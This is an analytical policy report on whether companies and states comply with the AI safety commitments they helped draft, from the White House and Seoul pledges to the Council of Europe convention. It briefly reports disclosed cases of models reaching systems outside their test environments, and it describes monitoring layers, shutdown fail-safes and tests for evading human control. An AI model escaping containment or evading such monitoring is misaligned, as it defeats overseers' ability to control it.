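Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One indicator is whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. They scored 16 companies, including Apple, which signed in July 2024, on evidence the companies had published by the end of that year. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

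The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple did worst with four. Wang and colleagues report that the July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0 percent and the September signatories 44.6 percent, and that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other companies.

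These two comparisons largely measure the same gap, because the Forum's six members were all the July signatories except Inflection. Grouping the companies by both traits shows the differences more clearly.

| Companies | Signed | Joined the Forum | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | July 2023 | July 2023, as founders | 78.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | May 2024 | 66.7% |
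| Inflection | July 2023 | Did not join | 36.7% |
| Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | Did not join | 44.6% |
| Apple | July 2024 | Did not join | 13.3% |

The four companies whose heads met Harris in May 2023 have the four highest scores. That fits the claim that drafters comply better, but their existing work also most resembled what the commitments described. Inflection signed with them and scored no better than Palantir, but it is a poor test because Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024, and Inflection then stopped competing at the frontier.

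Wang and colleagues considered whether the July signatories did better because they had more time to publish evidence. Both groups had more than 15 months, so the researchers thought it more likely that the July signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments, which would be a selection effect. Selection alone can create a gap of this size. In the invented example of 100 states, compliance rates were 68.9 and 43.6 percent even though drafting changed nobody's conduct.

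A score from before July 2023 would help to show whether the commitments changed what companies did. If OpenAI had already met 22 of its 25 indicators that spring, the commitments would have changed little, whereas a rise from 12 would suggest they had mattered. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to show which actions they would not otherwise have taken.

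### What the scores measure

A company that protected its models well but published nothing about it received the same score as one that did nothing. The scores therefore partly measure openness, although only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Frontier developers publish long technical documents about their models, which probably gave them an advantage over companies that mainly sell software built on other companies' models.

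Other features of the scoring helped the later signatories. Four indicators concern provenance, meaning ways to mark or trace AI-generated audio and images. A company that made no models for generating audio or images received full marks for all four. Leaving out these indicators would widen the gap between the July and September signatories from about 24 points to 28.

Some indicators were also easy to satisfy because the text was vague. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company also did something that worked against it. For example, Meta received a point for protecting children because it worked with organisations that fight child sexual abuse, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some of that abuse.

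### Did the companies promise what they were already doing?

The scores for individual commitments only partly support the charge, often made by critics of voluntary commitments, that companies draft promises to do what they already do. The eight companies that made audio or image models averaged 83.9 percent on provenance. Six of them sat on the steering committee of a coalition that had been developing labels for such content since 2021. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them.

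For some of the commitments, most companies also could not show that they were complying. The lowest average score, 17 percent, was for protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run a copy. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and no company met every indicator. Wang and colleagues thought the commitment was a poor fit for some of the eleven because they barely develop models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared safety information with the government, or that their testers had covered every type of risk on the list.

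Drafters who wanted only to describe their existing practice would have left these items out, unless the administration insisted on them. Either way, most of the July signatories did not show that they had met the harder commitments, despite their influence over the text. In an earlier review, which Wang and colleagues discuss, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven July signatories what they had done in the first year. It found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information and reporting to the public.

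### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at their Seoul summit in May 2024. The main idea was that a developer would state in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous without stronger protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces this idea to proposals in 2023 by METR itself, a non-profit that evaluates models. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, OpenAI published the next in December, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the Seoul commitments.

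So three companies already had what the text called for when they signed it. Their policies were the model for the text, whoever wrote the final wording. Because they complied before they made the commitment, their compliance is weak evidence about whether drafting changes conduct.

The other 13 original signatories are a better test of the promise, which was to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Naver, a South Korean company, did so in 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42, which is based in Abu Dhabi, published theirs in the first half of February 2025. xAI produced a draft that applied only to future models, promised to finish it within three months, and published the final version in August.

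Von Stein found that governments had often changed their policies before signing the IMF's Article VIII. By contrast, most of the AI companies without a framework signed first and published one as the deadline arrived. Some might have done so anyway, but five of them are unlikely to have chosen the same two weeks by chance. This is fairly good evidence that a public promise with a date affected conduct, but not that co-authorship did, because the companies whose conduct changed had not supplied the model for the text.

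By December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published policies. Ten were among the 16 original signatories, and two, Magic and Nvidia, were among the four that joined later. The other six original signatories, which had signed in Seoul, were not on the list: IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

The policies also differ in content. METR looked for nine common elements and found that all 12 policies described some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 did all three. Half of these six came from the companies that supplied the template for the pledge. But the Seoul text let companies define thresholds in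 other ways, such as by estimating risk, so a policy without capability thresholds did not necessarily break the promise.

### Companies that rewrote their own rules

A state normally needs the other parties' agreement to change a treaty, but a company can amend its own safety policy alone, and several have. Google DeepMind strengthened its framework in 2025 by adding harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) to the risks it covers. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracked and allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

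Anthropic made the largest change. Its original policy committed it to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that did not promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that pausing alone while competitors continued would not help anyone.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that authors feel bound by their own words. Anthropic had pioneered this kind of commitment, published its own voluntarily and defended it in public for more than two years. Anthropic's reasoning is closer to the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, in which deeper restraint makes cheating more tempting and so needs a stronger threat of retaliation. The Seoul commitments contain no such threat. A company that stops training loses customers and staff to rivals, who face no penalty for continuing.

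Companies have also been slow to carry out smaller promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a document on its safety testing about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its account of the model's safety tests the following month.

Compliance with the Seoul commitments has been harder to interpret since January 2026, when a California law, Senate Bill 53, began requiring large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A company that follows its framework may now do so because it promised to, because it helped to draft the commitments, or because the state can fine it.

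### The European code and the companies that refused it

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show that they meet those duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the code with many interested groups, and signatories would face less paperwork and have more legal certainty.

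Drafting began in September 2024, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations registered to take part. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote three drafts, invited comments on each, and published the final text on 10 July 2025. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which campaign groups criticised as privileged access. The developers could argue and propose wording, but the chairs decided the final wording. The developers therefore had more say than the Vietnamese firms that answered questions about a draft, but less than a government negotiating a treaty.

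The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, the only other member of the Frontier Model Forum in 2024, refused. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta had the same opportunity to comment as the companies that signed, so access to the drafting was not enough to win its consent. Its objection was to the content, though it may have felt ignored, and Kaplan had already called the draft unworkable in February 2025.

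xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and that the copyright chapter overreached. It must therefore show that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright by other means. The chapter that xAI accepted applies only to the most advanced models, while copyright rules affect what data a developer can use to train any model. A company that can sign by the chapter will tend to choose the chapters that cost it least.

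Although the same law binds Meta and the code's signatories, comparing them may not show whether the code improves compliance. Meta declined to sign because it objected to what the code required, so a worse record could reflect that objection rather than the refusal to sign. The signatories also continue to influence the code through a taskforce on how to apply it, which the Commission's AI Office chairs.

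The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026. It had said that until then it would treat signatories that fell short as acting in good faith and help them comply. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Findings from the first four months of enforcement could cover only a few developers, too few to separate the effect of taking part in drafting from that of size, legal advice or the wish to avoid a fine.

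### The chemical industry's code

The chemical industry has a longer record of how well companies keep rules they wrote themselves. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's main trade body, later adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which set principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. Members had to accept the programme, but it had no explicit penalties for those that ignored it.

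*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. The comparison was possible because American law required factories to report their toxic releases whether or not their owners had joined. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, so comparing pollution levels would have made the programme look harmful even if it did nothing.

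King and Lenox avoided this by comparing how fast firms improved, and found that members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. They concluded that firms had probably used membership to gain a better reputation without paying for the changes, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later studied the programme with methods that accounted for firms choosing whether to join. They found that pollution, weighted by toxicity, was about 16 percent higher at members' plants than at comparable plants. In a companion study, they found that the programme cut the likelihood of an accident by roughly two thirds. One possible reason the code reduced accidents but not pollution is that an explosion can destroy the owner's plant and kill its workers, while most pollution harms people outside the plant.

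AI companies' promises can be divided in a similar way. A developer has its own reasons to stop a rival from stealing its model, or to stop a model from damaging its computers. It has less reason to delay releasing a profitable model that might help a stranger build a weapon. The chemical record suggests that companies will neglect the self-written promises that address harms to outsiders.

The comparison is imperfect. A trade association wrote the chemical code for well over 100 members, most of which presumably had little say in its wording. A small number of AI companies shaped the White House and Seoul texts, and governments took part. The chemical studies also measured conduct without relying on what firms chose to disclose, whereas the study of the White House commitments used only the companies' own publications.

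### The accord that Meta's chief executive drafted

Authorship is easier to trace in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began planning it after a conversation at a state dinner. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before a White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support, and according to two people familiar with the meeting, he and administration officials also helped shape the text.

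The companies promised four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and so should an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legal duty and sets no penalty.

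The companies therefore had very different parts in producing the same text:

| Part in the accord | Companies |
|---|---|
| Drafted it | Meta |
| Helped to shape it | Nvidia |
| Signed it | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI |
| Had leaders at the lunch but did not sign | Amazon, Microsoft |

If authorship creates a stake in the accord, Meta should do more to carry it out than companies that first saw it as a draft. If the text simply suits its author, Meta should be able to comply without changing much, while others may have to change more. Either result would be interesting because Meta refused the European code, and the study of the 2023 commitments found no public evidence that it protected its model weights. But Meta is the only principal drafter, so any difference between it and the other companies could come from something else about Meta.

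The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took xAI's place in the December talks.

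Meeting the December deadline will be weak evidence that the companies have changed their conduct. All six signatories already had safety policies that described some form of internal or external oversight, according to METR's count a year earlier. Hiring an auditor is also a visible step, like passing a money-laundering law, and a company can do it in weeks. The deadlines don't set a date for the auditors to finish their work.

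Recent incidents complicate the test further. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached systems outside their test environments, which the accord asks companies to prevent. They would have had strong reasons to improve their controls even if Zuckerberg had not drafted any of it. Amazon and Microsoft are a possible comparison because they face similar commercial pressures but have not signed. However, both were among the six highest scorers on the 2023 commitments, so they may match or outperform the signatories for reasons unrelated to the accord.

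What an auditor finds would be more informative than whether a company has appointed one. Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so outsiders can compare Meta with the others only if the companies publish the findings.

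## Have states stood by the AI agreements they negotiated?

Most of the promises governments have made about AI are summit declarations with no legal force. The main exception is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a Council of Europe treaty. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, although its 46 member states include all 27 EU members.

### A treaty that only its negotiators can sign

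The Council of Europe's 46 members negotiated the convention with the EU and 11 outside states. Five of these were Latin American (Uruguay, Peru, Mexico, Costa Rica and Argentina), and the others were the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, most recently Albania in June, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Only the EU had ratified it, a step the Council of Europe (2026) announced that May.

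Only those that helped to negotiate the convention may sign it, so every signatory took part in the drafting. Other states can join only once the convention is in force and every party agrees to invite them, according to a note from the Council of Europe (2025). To enter into force, the convention needs ratification by five signatories, at least three of them Council members, according to alainberset.ch, the website of the Council's secretary general. A study that compared drafters with other states would therefore find that only drafters had signed, even if taking part had made none of them more willing to sign.

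Members of the Council of Europe had votes on the committee that drafted its AI convention, while the 11 outside states were observers without votes. The EU signed on behalf of its members, which doesn't show whether each was willing to sign. Of the 19 other Council members, 15 (79 percent) have signed, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. Of the outside states, only Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay (45 percent) have signed. These rates fit the idea that a stronger role in drafting makes a state more likely to sign.

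With only 30 states, the gap could also be due to chance. If the 20 signatures had been spread among the states at random, the voting members would have led by at least this much about 7 percent of the time. Members are also used to joining the Council's treaties, which could explain their higher rate. A wish to please the EU doesn't seem to explain it, since seven of the nine members that were EU candidates in 2024 have signed, and so have eight of the other ten.

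Formal votes were also a poor guide to influence. Participants interviewed for *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) said the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks, though neither had a vote of its own. Hoxtell reports that Canada and Japan, among others, backed the American position. The United States, Canada and Japan have all signed the treaty, compared with two of the other eight outside states. A gap this large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time, but the governments that cared most about the treaty probably also argued hardest over it.

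### How the treaty came to treat private companies

Negotiators disagreed most over how the treaty should apply to private companies. The European Commission wanted it to cover public bodies and companies by default, while American negotiators wanted it to cover a country's companies only if its government opted in, according to the National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* reported that the talks reached a stalemate over this.

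The United States and the European Commission were both protecting their domestic positions. Congress had not settled how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could act only within existing law, so its negotiators didn't want a treaty that got ahead of domestic policy. The Commission was still negotiating the EU's AI Act. Hoxtell reports that Commission officials deliberately slowed the treaty talks until they had a formal mandate in November 2022. They also made sure that complying with the AI Act would satisfy the treaty.

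The compromise is in Article 3 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". When it signs or ratifies, it must declare which it will do, and it can change its declaration at any time. In the three declarations made so far, Norway says it will apply the principles to companies, Ukraine says it will take other measures, and the EU says it will rely on the AI Act.

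A government that can choose its own measures and revise them later will find this part of the treaty hard to break. The United States got most of the flexibility it wanted, and the EU got a treaty it could carry out through a law it had already passed. This is consistent with drafters complying because the text suits them. If that is why they comply, a good compliance record would be weak evidence that the treaty had changed anyone's conduct.

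The negotiators also excluded national defence from the treaty and let governments exempt activities that protect their national security. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is excluded too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of a developer's work on a frontier model before release may therefore fall outside the treaty, although that is when the company can most easily stop a dangerous model.

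Smaller changes went in the same direction. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* preserves a December 2023 draft with three competing versions of one sentence in the preamble. One version called for "lawful, ethical, non-discriminatory, accountable, safe and transparent" design and use of AI. The final sentence begins the same way but refers only to fostering "trustworthiness". A preamble creates no duties, but the edit shows how negotiators can settle a disagreement by choosing a word that each can interpret differently.

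Campaign groups that wanted a stricter treaty had less access. In January 2023 the negotiating committee excluded them from its drafting group, though they could still comment as observers. Four of them, including AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials, protested in a statement that appears in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The groups had asked for independent oversight and outright bans on some uses of AI. The final treaty requires parties to set up oversight bodies, but only to assess whether bans are needed.

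Many European governments accepted a weaker text to attract more countries. According to Hoxtell, the Commission and eight EU members, including Germany, France and Spain, thought wide participation mattered more than an ambitious treaty that few would join. So far only five countries outside Europe have signed, and four of the five Latin American countries that negotiated the treaty have not. The earlier study of global environmental treaties by Bernauer and colleagues found little sign that specific obligations deter states from joining, so the concessions may have gained less than the Commission hoped. Still, the United States might not have signed a treaty that covered companies by default.

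### Signatures without ratifications

Two years after the convention opened, 20 states had signed it but no state had ratified it. Elsig and Milewicz found a similar gap in other treaties, where diplomats influence signature and domestic politics decides ratification. Of the two dominant negotiators, the EU, which had its own AI law, ratified the convention, while the United States, which signed under the Biden administration, did not.

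It may be too early to call this a failure. The Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime had the same threshold for entering into force and received its fifth ratification after about 28 months. The United States took nearly five years to ratify that convention, which now has more than 70 parties. The AI convention will reach 28 months in January 2027 but needs four more ratifications, so it is behind the earlier convention's pace.

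Nobody can have broken the convention yet, because it is not in force. Its main review body, a conference of the parties, will have no role until it is. Even the EU's record will be hard to interpret, because the EU has said it will carry out its obligations towards companies through the AI Act. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by the critic Anton Leicht, who points out that the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of that Act. Any such delay would be a decision about European law and would have little to do with the treaty.

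### The summit declarations

At AI summits, the host's officials usually write a first draft and settle most of the wording with other governments before ministers arrive. At the first summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States and China signed the same declaration. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) uses it as an example of how such texts balance AI's promise against its dangers. The signatories praised AI's "enormous global opportunities" and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

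The table gives the number of governments that signed each of the main declarations, leaving out the EU and other organisations.

| Declaration | Governments | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
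| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 by 10 November | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |

Britain led the drafting at Bletchley and co-hosted the Seoul summit, but nine months after Seoul it refused to sign the Paris statement. It said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. At the Paris summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. Both governments had sent officials to the talks and objected to the direction of the text.

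The New Delhi declaration attracted the most signatures, although most signatories probably had little influence on its wording. It mainly endorsed voluntary, non-binding initiatives, so signing committed governments to almost nothing. Governments seem quite willing to sign agreements that others wrote when they commit to little by signing.

At a separate series of summits on military AI, support may have fallen because the texts became more specific. In 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action at The Hague. A similar number endorsed a more concrete text in Seoul the following year, but China did not. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. Diplomats thought some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies,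 but relations between the United States and its allies had also worsened.

### What the signatories did next

Some promises from the early summits led to action. Bletchley's signatories supported a scientific review of advanced AI, and an international team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. An international network of government testing bodies first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were the EU and nine countries, all of which had signed at Bletchley.

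This record is weak evidence that signing changed what governments did. Britain and the United States had announced their institutes at about the time of the Bletchley summit, so the later promises partly restated existing plans. Kenya was a founding member of the network even though it had not signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris signatories want it to make test results easier to compare between countries.

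Governments did worse on a harder promise. In the Seoul ministers' statement, they said they would work on identifying when the risks from frontier models would be severe without adequate safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals ready to discuss before the summit in France. The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no such thresholds, and two of the Seoul signatories, Britain and the United States, refused to sign it. In the Paris Call, 21 months after that summit, governments and companies again promised a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, again without a date.

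The governments most active in drafting the Seoul plan were among those that broke with it. The change of government in the United States explains part of this, since Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. But Britain had the same government for the seven months before the summit, and France, which had signed in Seoul, set the agenda in Paris.

Outside the summits, the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has made the best-known attempt to score promises of this kind, covering AI pledges among many others. Its volunteers and staff select commitments from each G7 summit and give every member a score of +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure or for acting against the pledge. They then convert the average to a percentage, in which 0 becomes 50 percent. If five of eight members comply fully, two partly and one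 not at all, the average is 0.5, which becomes 75 percent, although only 62.5 percent of members complied fully.

These scores can show which G7 members do more than others, but not whether drafting helped. Every member negotiates the summit texts, so there are no states that didn't take part to compare them with. A government also receives full marks for a policy it had already planned. Scores for non-members that later endorsed a G7 text would be more useful, especially if the scorers recorded what each government was doing beforehand. The Hiroshima Process, the G7's set of principles for advanced AI, would suit this comparison because governments outside the G7 have since joined a group that supports it.

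### The Paris Call after a month

The Paris Call contains few government promises that outsiders could check. The copy on Government.nl commits policymakers to offering secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees, to report systemic risks. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. A government that has done neither after two years would clearly have fallen short.

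The rest of the wording is looser. Governments "recognize the need" for legal frameworks to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. On incidents, they recognize the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A government could meet that promise by discussing a mechanism and deciding against it.

Some promises may also require little change. EU law already requires France, Finland and the Netherlands to protect people who report breaches of the AI Act, so the whistleblower clause adds to their obligations only for risks that the Act doesn't cover. The clause could add more in Bahrain or Sierra Leone. A comparison of the nine governments would have to account for that difference, or it could credit a European government for protections that an earlier directive required.

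Companies accepted firmer language on some points. Developers promised to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down a model they control, including during training and internal use. They promised outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices and arrangements. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

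Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone were not on the early list of signatories that the Prime Minister of Canada published. They may have taken part in the talks and needed another day for approval at home. If they instead joined only after the text was final, they would be useful test cases, because having drafted it could not explain their later conduct.

### The states that were absent

In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI checked which states had taken part in a sample of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none of them, and seven states in all of them. The initiatives were the OECD and G20 AI principles, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, the Bletchley and Seoul ministerial texts, and the drafting group for the Council of Europe's convention.

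The choice of initiatives affected both figures. Only G7 members could have taken part in all seven, because one was a G7 statement. The Council's drafting group included its 46 members and ten outside states that belong to the UN. Those 56 are three quarters of the 75 states that the UN body counted as present, and many of the smaller ones, such as San Marino and Moldova, took part in little else. The UN body also counted drafting a treaty and endorsing a finished declaration as the same kind of participation.

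Schwab and colleagues nonetheless point out that the states from outside the Council of Europe that negotiated the convention included none from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. Natorski concludes that few states take part continuously in the most significant AI initiatives. Later gatherings have included more states. More than 80 governments signed the New Delhi declaration, and all 193 UN members could take part when the General Assembly adopted its first resolutions on AI in 2024. But states were asked for even less in those texts than in the Bletchley declaration.

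Judging by the laws governments have passed, absent states don't seem less willing to regulate AI. Vietnam and Kazakhstan, which had joined none of the seven initiatives, passed general AI laws in late 2025. Seven countries had taken part in all of the initiatives. At the end of that year, three of them, Canada, Britain and the United States, had no comparable national law. Japan had passed one without penalties, and France, Germany and Italy were under the EU's AI Act. These countries are too different for the comparison to measure an effect of absence, and a law can be strict on paper but weak in practice. Still, the comparison counts against the assumption that governments regulate AI more readily because they took part in the early meetings.

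None of the seven texts required a state to pass such a law. The Bletchley and Seoul declarations called for governments to cooperate, share research and think about thresholds. A state could stay out of both, do nothing about frontier AI, and still behave much like most of the signatories. The lack of a visible difference may reflect how little the texts required, and a norm that required costly testing or limits on training could produce a larger difference.

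Some governments have cited their absence from the drafting as a reason to refuse a binding treaty. India has long made this objection to the 2001 cybercrime convention, which European states wrote with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa. Brazil resisted for similar reasons but joined in 2022. Many other states that had no part in the drafting, including Ghana and Nigeria, have joined. So absence can delay agreement and give a reluctant government an argument against joining, but other governments join anyway when they want what the treaty offers, such as help from foreign police in obtaining electronic evidence.

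Other states have responded by promoting texts of their own. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), from a programme of the China-based World Internet Conference, lists China's Global AI Governance Initiative, its action plan and its proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The report recommends a framework centred on the UN and argues that differences in countries' development, capacity and priorities hinder cooperation. China attended the Bletchley summit, so exclusion alone can't explain why it turned to its own initiatives. But it wasn't at the Council of Europe's talks, and Hoxtell reports that some American participants saw that treaty as a tool in the rivalry with China.

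Cameroon and Ghana joined the Council's AI committee as observers in 2025, after the convention had opened for signature. They can take part in the committee's further work, but they can't join the treaty until at least four more signatories have ratified it and all the parties have then agreed to invite them.

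## Who needs to be present when frontier AI safety principles are first written?

Cameroon and Ghana can now comment on a treaty whose text other governments settled without them. Whether they should have been included from the start depends on the purpose of participation. Calls for wider participation usually rest on two claims, that states follow rules they helped write and that nobody should have to live under rules that others wrote alone. The evidence for the first claim is mixed, but the second is about fairness and could be right even if drafting had no effect on compliance.

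### Four tests for a seat

Some actors can defeat a norm by refusing it. If one large producer of a harmful chemical keeps selling it, buyers can switch to that producer, and everyone else's restraint achieves little. Other governments therefore need that producer's country to agree. Letting it help draft the rule is one way to win agreement, because it can ask for the changes it needs, but money or the threat of lost trade may work as well. The compliance of such actors is necessary whether or not helping to draft the norm makes them more willing to comply.

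An enforcement test for who should be present would add the bodies that must pass or apply the rule at home, such as parliaments, regulators and courts. The reason is also compliance, because a rule that diplomats sign can fail when it reaches these bodies. A regulator who reads an early draft can point out that her office has no power to demand the documents a clause mentions. That problem is much easier to fix before governments adopt the text.

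Drafters also need people who know how the technology works. If a rule requires the wrong laboratory test, every company can comply and the danger will remain, so including these experts improves effectiveness more than compliance. Their knowledge justifies consulting them but not giving them a vote, since they can explain how a test fails without having any say in what governments do about it.

The harm test rests on fairness. People who live below a dam have a claim to be heard on its safety rules even if the operator would follow those rules just as carefully without their input. Supporters of inclusion who rely only on the compliance argument could lose a good case if a better study found no effect. A fair process may also make people more likely to comply, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

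These tests justify different roles in drafting. An actor that can defeat a norm already has a veto in practice, and will probably ignore the text if it was only an observer at the conference. Enforcers need early drafts and a chance to propose wording. Fairness to the people who would bear the harm requires at least a hearing, reasons when drafters reject their requests, and some way to reopen the rule. It may require more when the harm could be catastrophic. But giving every affected state a veto would be unfair, because any one of 193 governments could block a rule that protects the other 192.

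### A rule on testing models before release

For example, a principle might require developers to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or evading human control, before releasing it. In the table, the first two columns after the actor's name concern compliance, the third concerns effectiveness and the last concerns fairness.

| Actor | Could defeat the rule by refusing? | Must pass or enforce it? | Has knowledge the text needs? | Would bear the harm? |
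|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leading developers | Yes, if the rule is voluntary | No, but they must carry it out | More than anyone | Partly, though most harm falls on others |
| Legislatures | At home | Yes | Of domestic law | Through the people they represent |
| Safety institutes | No | Some would run the tests | Yes | No more than others |
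| States without frontier developers | Rarely | For local use | Of local languages and uses | Yes |
| Civil society groups | No | No | Some do | Through the people they speak for |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all have their headquarters in the United States, so a testing rule that the US government rejected would not cover most of the important AI companies. The EU can require tests of models sold in Europe, but it has less power over a model that a company uses only in its American offices.

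China's refusal would matter partly because Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A refusal by either China or the United States would also give the other country's companies a reason to skip tests that slow them down. All the governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 signed the main declaration. The next day a smaller group of leaders agreed a statement on safety testing, as Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. That statement is the closest thing to a founding text on this principle, but China wasn't in the group that agreed it. China wasn't a founding member of the international network of testing bodies either.

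Scholars differ over how much power developers have. Natorski argues that states still make the decisive choices when they set agendas, negotiate and carry out non-binding AI agreements. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, stresses that a few companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Both can be right because governments control what a declaration says, while companies control what happens in their laboratories. A company can avoid a voluntary commitment to test by declining to make it. But a legislature can bind a company that objects. Meta, for example, remained subject to the EU's AI Act after it rejected the code of practice. Developers therefore need a veto only if governments have decided not to legislate. They have a much stronger claim to be heard as experts, since they work with the models before anyone outside sees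 them.

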